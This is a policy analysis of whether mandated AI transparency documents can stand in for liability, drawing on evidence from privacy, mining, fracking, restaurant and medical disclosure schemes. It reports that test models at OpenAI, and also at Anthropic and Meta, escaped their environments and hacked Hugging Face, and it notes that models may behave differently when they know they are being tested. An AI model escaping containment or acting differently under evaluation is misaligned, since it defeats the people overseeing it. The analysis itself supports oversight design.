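Edelman took the safety ratings from SiteAdvisor and sat on the company's advisory board. SiteAdvisor's software registered with sites to measure how much junk mail followed, and installed their downloads to check for spyware. TRUSTe's rules mostly covered other things, so a site could send its users hundreds of emails a week and still deserve TRUSTe's seal. The seal would then be accurate, but visitors would misunderstand it.

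TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every successful applicant first had to change its policies, practices or website. If so, some certified sites may have been even worse before certification, and Edelman's comparison can't rule that out. But TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had not concluded that any of them required a member to change anything. It also collected fees from its members. In 2014 it settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it claimed to perform.

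Edelman's result is the closest real-world test of the earlier prediction that a weakly enforced safe harbor would attract the developers with the most to hide. It covers only one market, but the mechanism doesn't depend on anything specific to websites.

### App labels filled in wrongly

Firms can still give false answers on a fixed form like the banks'. Since December 2020, Apple has required app makers to complete a standard label that lists the data an app collects and what it is used for, but Apple doesn't verify the answers.

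In *Lalaine*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2022) ran 5,102 iPhone apps automatically and compared the data each app sent with its privacy label. The labels of 3,423 apps (67%) didn't match. Of these, 3,281 left out data that the app collected, and 1,628 gave the wrong purpose for collecting it. In 347 cases, the label said the data was for the app's own functions when it was used for advertising.

The 67% applies to apps the researchers selected from an initial 366,685, mainly those that could access sensitive data or whose label contradicted their privacy policy, and not to the whole App Store. When the researchers checked their software against human testers, about 89% of the mismatches it reported were real, but it found only 61% of those the humans had found, largely because it couldn't log in to many apps or reach every screen. The humans found mismatches in 64 of the 81 apps they could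 test, and the software flagged 49.

Many developers seem not to have known their labels were wrong. Apps often contain code from advertising and analytics companies, and the developer has to declare whatever that code collects. Xiao and colleagues read 18 such companies' instructions for filling in the label and found 14 sets wrong, incomplete or vague. One company collected precise locations through its code in 76 apps but didn't instruct developers to declare this.

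A startup that builds a dosing tool on a large lab's model would have the same problem. It might publish a false statement about training data in good faith because the lab had misinformed it. Fining the startup would encourage it to ask better questions, but only the lab could correct the error for everybody.

### What a signature proves

A hospital uses a signed consent form as evidence that a doctor and patient discussed the treatment, but recordings suggest that these discussions are often incomplete. Braddock, Edwards and colleagues (*Informed Decision Making in Outpatient Practice*, 1999) taped 1,057 visits to American primary care doctors and surgeons, and judged that 9% of the 3,552 decisions were fully informed. Doctors usually described the treatment or test, but checked the patient's understanding in only 1.5% of decisions. Many of these decisions were routine and needed no signature,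 so the study doesn't show how often a signed form misdescribes what the doctor said.

In *Quality of Informed Consent in Cancer Clinical Trials*, Joffe, Cook and colleagues (2001) surveyed 207 patients who had recently given written consent to join a trial. Ninety percent were satisfied with the consent process. Yet 70% didn't recognise that the treatment was unproven, and 63% didn't recognise that taking part might carry extra risk.

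Those forms may have been accurate. The signature shows that the patient received the form, but a court may treat it as evidence of more than that. The RISE Act has a similar weakness, because a developer meets one of its conditions by giving professionals documentation. A hospital's record that it received the kidney warning wouldn't show that the physician on the ward had heard of it.

### AI companies' promises to the White House

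Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made voluntary AI safety commitments to the White House. These included outside testing of models before release and protection of model weights, the files needed to run a copy of a model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI had the highest, 83%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

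Unlike the privacy researchers, who could watch the apps run, Wang and colleagues had to rely on what the companies disclosed. A score of zero therefore means that a company published no evidence of keeping its promise, not that it broke the promise. This matters most for security, where a company that protects its weights well but avoids describing how might get the same score as one that does nothing. Outsiders can't distinguish the two, and neither could a judge who had only the documents.

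### New York City's hiring law

New York City began enforcing a law on hiring algorithms in July 2023. Employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates must get an independent audit for race and sex bias every year, publish a summary, and notify applicants. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment, and in practice each employer decides whether its tool does so.

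Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The some 95% of employers with no audit report posted were not necessarily breaking the law, since many may not use such tools or may have decided that theirs fall outside it. The study's title refers to the fact that outsiders could not tell which employers were breaking the law.

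The published audits were reassuring, but they may give too favorable a picture. They compare how often a tool selects candidates from different groups, and nearly all the ratios they reported were above 0.8, the level below which regulators often see a warning sign. Employers with worse results may have stopped using the tool, which would be a success for the law, but they may instead have decided that the law didn't apply to them.

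In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office published an audit of the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The agency relied largely on complaints, but applicants have no reason to complain if they never learn that software rejected them. It had received two complaints in two years.

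### Alleged breaches since SB 53 took effect

California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow their own published frameworks since January 2026. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a division of labour in which companies design and disclose their own safety practices and the government checks their claims.

The first public accusation came within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that the framework required extra safeguards against deception and sabotage for such a model, and that OpenAI had released it without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was "confident" it had complied. OpenAI read the framework as requiring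 those safeguards only if the model could also operate independently for long periods, and said its tests indicated that this model couldn't.

OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that the safety report it published with the model was meant to clarify it. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect tests. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before releasing the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous.

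The two disputes were over what OpenAI had promised and what its model could do. OpenAI may be right about both, but nobody outside the company could have known beforehand which safeguards the framework guaranteed. An adherence clause is hard to enforce when the developer can interpret its own promise after the fact. Courts often read an unclear insurance policy against the insurer that wrote it, and a statute could have them read unclear frameworks against the developer. California's attorney general wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

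In a more serious incident in late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI disclosed this even though SB 53 didn't require it to. The incident fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, called the law's failure to cover the hack a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

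In August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that tougher rules might also help OpenAI by hindering its competitors. Safety and competitive advantage are both plausible motives. Whatever the motive, the gap in the law is real, because a developer could fully follow a framework about released models while an unreleased one broke into another company's servers.

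California was able to investigate OpenAI without needing SB 53. Its Justice Department opened a formal inquiry in August and subpoenaed the company in September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in November. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. These allegations are for a court to decide. If the case goes ahead, the state will be able to demand internal records, which people reading OpenAI's published documents cannot do.

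### Changing the document instead of the conduct

A developer can rewrite a promise it doesn't want to keep. Anthropic's original 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026, the company removed its commitments to unilateral pauses. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also adds regular public risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals.

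Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while less careful ones continued, the world could end up less safe. It also said that the science of testing models hadn't produced the clear answers its thresholds needed, that one company couldn't achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone, and that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments no longer made sense with competitors racing ahead.

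The argument about competitors has some force, since a pause by one company might only change which company builds the next model. Deleting a promise the company no longer intends to keep also has some merit. But Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would hurt the company. Employees, customers and others who relied on the old policy learned that it was binding only as long as the company agreed with it.

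Other changes have been smaller. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its stricter "ASL-3" security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, shortly before first applying the standard to a model. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable ones. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

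All of these changes were public, so they weren't false statements. They also show a flaw in judging developers by whether their conduct matches their documents. A developer that is in breach for skipping a promised test can become compliant by rewriting the document to remove the promise, without changing what it does.

Privacy law offers one way to deal with this. Gateway Learning, which sold the reading programme Hooked on Phonics, had promised customers that it wouldn't rent out their personal information. It rented the information out anyway, then rewrote its policy to permit this. In 2004 the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair, and the company settled. The company couldn't take back promises that earlier customers had relied on, though it could make weaker ones to new customers.

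That principle is harder to apply to AI, because the people a framework protects are mostly not customers and never relied on it. SB 53 requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but doesn't prevent the change. A statute that grants immunity would also have to specify which version the developer must have followed. Otherwise the maker of the dosing tool could delete the kidney tests from its protocol, release an untested update the next day, and truthfully claim in court that it had followed its protocol.

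## When published information has changed conduct

Some of the best evidence that publishing information can change conduct comes from American mines. Government inspectors write much of a mining company's safety record, so the company can't rewrite it the way a developer can rewrite its protocol.

### Safety records in mining companies' financial reports

In April 2010, an explosion at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Three months later, Congress included a section on mine safety in the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mainly about financial regulation. The section requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to include their safety records. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011) lists the required information, including violations, penalties, legal actions and deaths. If an inspector issues an "imminent danger order", which indicates a particularly serious breach,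 the company must announce it in a separate filing.

Mine operators already reported this information to the federal agency that inspects mines, which published it on its website. So any effect of the rule comes from putting the information where investors would see it.

*The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners file with the SEC to mines whose owners don't. Both groups have the same inspectors, so the second group gives an idea of what would have happened without the Dodd-Frank disclosure rule. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, safety citations in the first group fell by about 11% relative to the second, and injuries fell by 13%. Productivity fell by 0.9%, which suggests that companies changed how they ran their mines as well as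 what they reported.

Mine operators report the injuries at their own mines, so a company could lower its count by hiding some. Massey had kept two sets of safety books, according to ISHN's *Wall Street reforms will open mining companies' safety records* (2011). But citations, which inspectors write, also fell, even after adjusting for the hours inspectors spent at each mine.

Investors seem to have been the reason for the change in conduct. When a company announced a danger order in an SEC filing, mutual funds cut their holdings more than twice as much as when the order appeared only on the inspectors' website. The typical share-price reaction was also 1.4 percentage points worse. Socially responsible investment funds reacted especially strongly.

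The explosion itself may explain part of the improvement. *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining* found that accident rates at mines in the same state fell by 18% to 80% in the second year after a disaster. Comparing the two groups of mines removes this effect only if the explosion alarmed managers in both groups equally. Massey was a listed company, so the explosion may have alarmed managers at other listed companies more than managers elsewhere.

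Direct punishment also reduces injuries in mines, but with a larger loss of productivity. A 2006 law introduced fines of up to $220,000 for "flagrant" violations. After inspectors issued one, injuries fell by 20% and productivity by 6%, according to *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity (2020)*. That study looked at mines with serious violations, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the disclosure study's, but disclosure appears to have reduced productivity fairly little for what it achieved. Disclosure also applies to fewer mines. Woody, in *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*, objects that the rule can't make mining as a whole safe because it covers only companies registered with the SEC.

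### Fracking and local pressure

Fracking releases oil and gas by pumping fluid into rock at high pressure, and the wastewater can pollute streams. Many US states responded by requiring operators to disclose information about their wells and the fluids they used.

States introduced these rules at different times, so researchers could compare changes in water quality where a rule had taken effect with changes where none had. Bonetti, Leuz and Michelon (2025), in *Internalizing Externalities through Public Pressure*, found that concentrations of salts characteristic of fracking fell by 9% to 14% in surface water. Drilling didn't fall significantly, so most of the improvement came from operators polluting less for the same amount of activity. They also found that operators spilled wastewater less often.

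Water quality improved most in places with strong local media, active civic groups and protests. The pressure can't have come mainly from customers, because they have no way of knowing which well their gas came from. A state might tighten other drilling rules when it requires disclosure, which could make disclosure look more effective than it was, but that wouldn't readily explain why water quality improved more where there was more local activism.

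This is encouraging for AI, because most of the people a frontier framework is meant to protect are not the developer's customers either. But people who live near a polluted stream know they are affected and can organise, whereas nobody knows in advance who the victims of an AI-enabled biological attack would be.

### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

For years, the most famous success of disclosure was the letter grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows. In November 1997, a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary kitchens. A month later, the county voted to make restaurants display their health inspection results, and from January 1998 inspectors gave each restaurant a card with a letter grade. Inspections had existed for years, so, as with the mines, the change was in who saw the results.

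Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. An A grade brought in 5% more revenue than a B, whereas scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20%, which is the crucial result because higher scores alone might only have meant that inspectors had become more lenient.

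The finding was very influential, and nearly 30 jurisdictions, from New York City to South Korea, have since adopted grading. Even Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who criticize mandated disclosure, once described the Los Angeles study as an effective "emblem of simplification".

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, at first assumed the result was correct. They were designing a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and its county, and planned to measure success by hospital admissions. But admissions there varied so erratically that the trial could easily have missed even a 20% effect. To find out why the effect had been so clear in Los Angeles, they collected hospital records from 1983 to 2009 and reports of laboratory-confirmed illness from 1990 to 2015. Jin and Leslie's hospital data covered only 1995 to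 1999.

The likely explanation was contaminated eggs. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by contamination at a single egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, then fell across the region as egg producers adopted stricter safety measures. In 1998, the year the cards arrived, the salmonella rate fell by about 20% in Los Angeles County and by about 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which didn't grade restaurants.

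Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, much of which had escaped the outbreak. They had also used other digestive disorders, which dirty kitchens don't cause, as a second comparison. A full calculation of this kind is

effect = (change in foodborne illness in LA − change elsewhere) − (change in other disorders in LA − change elsewhere)

Ho and colleagues compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Foodborne admissions fell by about 17% in both places, and admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 8% or 9% in both, so the effect of the cards is close to zero. Jin and Leslie had assumed in their model that the two kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. Because foodborne admissions there were falling while the others were rising, the average was nearly flat, which made the fall in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles look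 exceptional.

Ho and colleagues also ran the original model on the other Southern California counties, as if those counties had introduced cards in 1998, and found the same large "effect".

Jin and Leslie (2019), in a reply published under the same title, acknowledged that the fall in Los Angeles was not significantly different from the fall in the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles, so any such effect should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually. In the model, the effect appears everywhere at once, within the first three months of 1998, before inspectors could have visited every restaurant. The decline had also begun about three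 years before the cards were introduced.

The reanalysis is convincing, although admissions are too rare and erratic to rule out a small effect of grading on illness. The reanalysis also doesn't affect the findings on inspection scores and revenue, so the cards may well have changed how restaurants behaved during inspections without making diners measurably safer.

Grades can also be unreliable. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions, found that New York's inspectors differed so much from one another that the city's grades meant little. Where a grade appears matters too. When San Francisco's hygiene scores appeared on the review site Yelp, interest in buying from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others, according to *Digitizing Disclosure*. Adding a prominent alert to the worst restaurants reduced interest by a further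 9% and made them less likely to earn a second alert.

### Surgeons who could choose their patients

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. These report cards measured the outcome patients care about most and adjusted for how sick the patients were, but a surgeon can often see signs of danger that the adjustment misses.

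Suppose a surgeon operates on 100 patients, 90 with a 1% risk of dying and 10 with a 10% risk, and the published death rate isn't adjusted for risk. The expected death rate is 1.9%. Turning away the ten sickest patients lowers it to 1%, although the surgeon's skill hasn't changed and those ten may have needed the operation most.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues tested for this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003) by comparing records of elderly heart patients in the two states with those in the rest of the country. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals. But providers also shifted surgery towards healthier patients, costs rose, and health outcomes got worse, particularly for the sickest. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

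If its model card had to report an error rate, the maker of the dosing tool could similarly leave kidney patients out of the test. This would improve the tool's score without directly harming anyone, but hospitals would know less about the patients the tool was most likely to injure. A rule specifying which patients the test must include, and how many, would prevent this.

### What the successes have in common

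The mining and fracking rules had most of these four features: measured outcomes, a common format, comparable firms, and readers who could punish bad results. AI transparency documents have fewer of them.

| Feature | Mining and fracking rules | Model cards | Frontier frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Measured outcomes** | Violations and deaths in mines; fracking operators disclosed wells and fluids, while outsiders measured the water | Results of tests the developer chose | Mostly plans and thresholds |
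| **Common format** | The same counts for every mine; state rules for wells | Usually the developer's own | Some shared headings, but no shared measures |
| **Comparable firms** | Many similar mines and wells | Possible for tools that do the same job | A few developers with different tests and thresholds |
| **Readers able to punish** | Investors, local residents and the press | Hospitals and other large buyers | State officials, where a law requires the framework |

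Two successes are weak evidence for a general rule. The restaurant cards and the surgery report cards also had all four features, but there is no reliable evidence that the restaurant cards improved health, and the surgery report cards did harm. The features therefore seem to help disclosure work but don't guarantee that it will.

AI developers could adopt a common format fairly easily. U.S. Steel's mine-safety disclosure, for example, is a table with a row for each mine and columns for types of violation and order, proposed fines, and deaths. A missing answer would be easy to spot, as it is on the banks' standard privacy form.

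Running all dosing tools on the same patient records can also make them comparable. General-purpose models are harder to compare because people use them for thousands of different tasks. Developers' frameworks are harder still, because one company's "high" cybersecurity risk may not mean the same as another's. Even if two frameworks used identical terms, a reader would still need to know how each company tested its models.

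Measured outcomes are the hardest feature to reproduce. A hospital can count the wrong doses that its pharmacists catch, so a dosing tool's card could report how the tool performed in use as well as in tests. Catastrophes are too rare to measure this way. Suppose one developer has a 1% chance each year of causing a critical harm, and another has a 0.1% chance. After ten years, the first has about a 90% chance of a clean record and the second about a 99% chance, so readers could learn almost nothing from the record about a tenfold difference in danger.

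Test results have to substitute for the missing data on outcomes. A developer might measure how much its model helps novices with the steps of making a biological weapon. This is useful evidence, but the developer usually decides which steps to test and how hard to try to get the model to help. Users may later find ways around the safeguards that the testers didn't try, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. A developer can also improve its result by choosing an easier test, much as the surgeons could by choosing healthier patients.

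Mining offers a partial solution, because mine disasters are rare too. Inspectors cite mines for hazards that haven't yet killed anyone, and they issue enough citations to compare one mine with another. The AI equivalent would be a count of failed safeguards, security breaches and escapes from test environments. Illinois's SB 315 will require developers to report some incidents like these to the state. But the mining figures are credible largely because inspectors go into the mines and look for hazards. An AI count would need outside auditors with similar access, because otherwise the developers that looked least carefully for problems would have the best records.

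Hospitals can punish the maker of a bad dosing tool by switching to a competitor. Punishing an AI developer for a weak framework is harder, because customers may like the model and the danger falls mostly on other people. Local activists can sometimes make up for indifferent customers, as they did with fracking, but they had specific wells to protest about. A framework that says the developer *may* delay a release gives activists much less to protest about.

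### Disclosure without liability

These schemes required disclosure and left liability in place. Mine owners still had to pay fines for violations and compensate injured workers. Landowners could still sue over polluted water, diners over food poisoning and patients over careless surgery. The mining rule even added some liability, because companies have to file their safety data with the SEC and can face securities claims if the data is false (Mondaq, 2012).

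The studies therefore estimate the effect of adding disclosure to liability. The RISE Act and SB 3444 would instead replace liability with disclosure, at least for negligence, and no study here measures the effect of that. Suppose dosing tools injure 100 patients a year under ordinary law, and a compulsory model card reduces this to 87, the same 13% fall as in the mines. If the developers then received immunity and took less care, a rise of only 15% would bring injuries back to 100.

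The small size of the effects is also a problem for the bargain. In the earlier economic example, readers had to cut harm by 63% to make up for immunity and by 18% to make up for a weak presumption. Those numbers were invented, but in the best real cases, disclosure cut mining injuries by only 13% and water pollution from fracking by 9% to 14%. The mining figure may understate what disclosure can do, since that information was already public. But the fracking rules produced new information, and the improvement was about the same size.

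Disclosure might also work less well once liability is gone. Investors in a mining company worry about a danger order partly because it may lead to fines, a halt in production and legal claims. If a bad test result could no longer cost an AI developer much in court, its investors would have less reason to care about it. Protesters and hospitals would still care, so disclosure would still put some pressure on the developer.

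## Legal terms that tie protection to conduct

A legislature that protects developers from lawsuits can set terms that make the protection depend on what a developer does as well as what it publishes. Each such term guards against a different failure, but a determined developer could get around nearly all of them.

### Following the plan after release

SB 3444's adherence clause applies only until release. If it also covered deployment, the maker of the dosing tool could promise to rerun the kidney tests before every update and would lose its protection for skipping them a year later. Utah's chatbot law already works roughly this way, but nobody seems to have studied whether it has changed what companies do. The nearest evidence is Short and Toffel's finding that polluting facilities kept their commitments more often when regulators watched them closely, which suggests that the clause won't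 do much unless regulators monitor compliance closely.

Developers could avoid the clause by promising very little, or by deleting a promise just before breaking it. To help with deletions, a statute could let developers strengthen a protocol immediately but require 90 days' notice before they weaken it. The drawback is that a developer that finds a safeguard useless would have to keep running it for three months. The clause should also apply before release, since the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

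If developers lose all protection for any lapse, their lawyers will remove from the protocol every commitment that an engineer might fail to meet. A better rule would remove protection only when the lapse contributed to the harm, and would make the developer prove that it didn't. The RISE Act's rule on late updates instead makes the patient show that the lapse contributed, without having seen the developer's files.

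### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Outsiders mostly can't tell whether a developer is following its protocol, so an adherence clause needs someone with access to check. The best evidence on how to arrange such checks comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since the 1990s, Gujarat has required many polluting plants to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The plants chose and paid their auditors.

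Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this at about half of 473 plants, picked at random, for two years. At these plants:

- the researchers assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent technicians re-measured a random sample of the auditor's readings;
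- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot). The independent measurements showed that 59% did. Suspiciously many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

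The limits and fines were the same for both groups, so the plants presumably cleaned up because they expected the regulator to learn the truth. But the experiment changed four things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Random assignment without the re-measurement might have achieved much less.

More frequent inspections don't always reduce pollution. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment by the same researchers, in which Gujarat's regulator inspected a random group of plants more than twice as often as usual. Average emissions didn't fall significantly. The regulator cited more violations, but it was no better at finding extreme polluters and didn't impose more of the costly penalties.

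#### Illinois and California

The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 share the most important feature of Gujarat's old system, which is that the audited company hires the auditor. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This prevents an auditor from owning the developer's shares, but it can't sensibly prohibit the audit fee, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

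Illinois gives auditors better access. According to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the auditor must receive everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the published documents. The auditor must also report material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. But the auditor only has to check the developer's conduct against the developer's own framework, whereas Gujarat's auditors checked plants against legal limits. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that nobody can meaningfully audit a commitment such as "we may also solicit external expert input".

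California's SB 813 requires verifiers to be independent of the companies they assess, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. But the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to take part, an option that plants in Gujarat did not have.

#### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside assessors access without getting immunity in return. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access much like an employee's. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions to their reports but can't veto the reports. OpenAI (2026) named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, although OpenAI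 can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors can probably see far more than a Gujarat auditor could, but they are there at the company's invitation. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks, but those examiners work for the government, and a bank can't end the arrangement if it dislikes their findings. If a legislature made immunity depend on the assessors' reports, each company would have much more to gain from choosing lenient assessors. Those who are candid now might become less so, or might stop working there.

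Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also want audit findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which for AI can happen within days. They describe four levels of assurance. An auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, and they say the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

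Random assignment would be awkward with so few companies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, estimates that there are roughly five frontier labs and suggests that government assessors might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The re-measurement is easier to copy. An agency could rerun a random sample of a developer's tests on the same model and compare the answers, although it couldn't re-measure whether managers had taken an engineer's warning seriously.

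### Washington State's certified decision aids

Auditing a vague protocol achieves little, so a drafter may want a regulator to set the protocol's minimum content. Washington State has linked doctors' legal protection to documents that meet the state's standards. Its law is the closest real test of conditioning legal protection on transparency documents in AI.

The documents are patient decision aids, which are booklets, videos or websites that give a balanced account of treatment options. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 7.70.060 Consent form*, a patient who signs an ordinary consent form with the required contents can still win a claim that consent was missing by showing that this is more likely than not. If the patient instead signs a statement that they and the doctor used a certified aid to decide together, the patient needs "clear and convincing" evidence. If a jury thinks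 it 60% likely that the surgeon never explained a serious risk, the patient would overcome the ordinary form but probably not the statement.

The benefit is therefore a stronger presumption and, as with the Texas list of medical risks, it doesn't affect claims over careless surgery.

The certification rules in the Washington State Health Care Authority's *Patient Decision Aids* (2021) are much stricter than anything in the RISE Act. The authority assesses an aid's content, how its makers developed it, and its effectiveness. A certificate lasts five years. Makers must tell the authority about new information that might materially change the aid, and the authority can withdraw its approval. The maker pays the authority, but the authority chooses any outside reviewer, so the maker can't pick a lenient one. A doctor could still have a patient sign the statement without discussing the aid properly,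 because the authority certifies only the aid.

#### Few doctors took up the offer

Washington's 2007 law relied on national organisations to certify aids. In 2012 the legislature gave the state the power to certify them itself, but the state didn't accept aids for certification until April 2016. Doctors therefore had little or no way to earn the stronger protection for about nine years. California and Illinois face a similar risk if they write laws that depend on verifiers and auditors before enough of them exist.

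The Washington State Health Care Authority counted 44 certified patient decision aids in January 2024, according to the transcript of its *Washington State Shared Decision Making Workshop* (2024). Its *Patient decision aids (PDAs)* lists 31, 24 of them under end-of-life care. Only two concern surgery, one for hip arthritis and one for knee arthritis. If protection from lawsuits were the main attraction, there might be more aids about surgery.

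The state counts aids but apparently not the patients who sign the statement, so nobody can say exactly how often doctors earn the protection. The Bree Collaborative (2019), a health-care improvement group that the state set up, reported that sharing decisions with patients in this way "remains limited within clinical practice". It blamed lack of time and training, poor support from record systems, fear of lost revenue, and aids that didn't fit the patient.

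Bowen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Factors Affecting the Initiation of a Shared Decision Making Program*, interviewed people at three maternity providers that the state had chosen to try aids on giving birth after a caesarean. Even there, two of the three providers, with 57 of the project's 60 clinicians, used an aid whose maker hadn't applied for certification. Some clinicians cared about the legal protection because a failed attempt at vaginal birth can lead to a lawsuit. Others saw little new in the idea. One interviewee said of the difference from informed consent, "In theory, it's different, but it's not in practice."

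Part of the problem may be that the reward was small. An ordinary consent form already gives a doctor some protection, and the law doesn't let a patient use the lack of a decision aid as evidence against the doctor. Doctors also couldn't be sure that shared decisions would prevent lawsuits. The systematic review *Can shared decision-making reduce medical malpractice litigation?* found no clear evidence that they do. An AI developer that might face a billion-dollar claim has far more to gain from legal protection, and would probably respond more strongly than Washington's doctors did.

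#### Fewer hip and knee operations

Decision aids themselves may have reduced surgery and costs. In 2009, Group Health, a health system in Washington, began giving patients with hip and knee arthritis a video about their treatment options. Arterburn and colleagues compared 9,515 patients before and after the change. Over six months, hip replacements fell by 26%, knee replacements by 38%, and the cost of care by 12% to 21% (Group Health Research Institute's *Introducing decision aids may lower surgery for arthritis* (2012)).

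The stronger legal protection can't explain this. According to the Commonwealth Fund, the study's second period ran from January 2009 to July 2010. The state didn't certify any aid until about six years later. Group Health also paid its doctors a salary with no bonus for operating, so they lost no income when a patient declined surgery. It had other reasons to promote the aids, and one of its policy advisers had helped to bring about the 2007 law (Group Health Research Institute, 2012). The same enthusiasm for the aids could therefore have produced both the law and the programme.

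The videos alone may not explain the fall in operations either. Fierce Healthcare reported that they reached 41% of eligible hip patients and 28% of eligible knee patients. Even if every knee patient who got a video had then refused surgery, knee operations would have fallen by only about 28%, unless the videos went mainly to people likely to have surgery. *Creating a Culture to Promote Shared Decision Making at Group Health* (Arterburn, 2013) describes how Group Health also trained its doctors and monitored the programme. This could have affected patients who never saw a video. The study had no comparison group from the same years, and the recession may have led some people to postpone surgery.

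Randomised trials of other aids also found that patients tended to choose less invasive treatment, so the videos probably had some effect. The more useful lesson for AI is that Group Health changed its doctors' practice without the legal reward, which seems to have changed little once it became available.

### Letters that other companies can read

A regulator can also improve documents by criticising them one at a time. The SEC publishes its comment letters after each review ends, so companies can see what its staff told a rival. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, studied companies that had received no letter. These companies changed their risk factor disclosures more the following year if the SEC had commented on those of the industry leader, a close rival or many of their peers. They also made the disclosures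 more specific to their own business.

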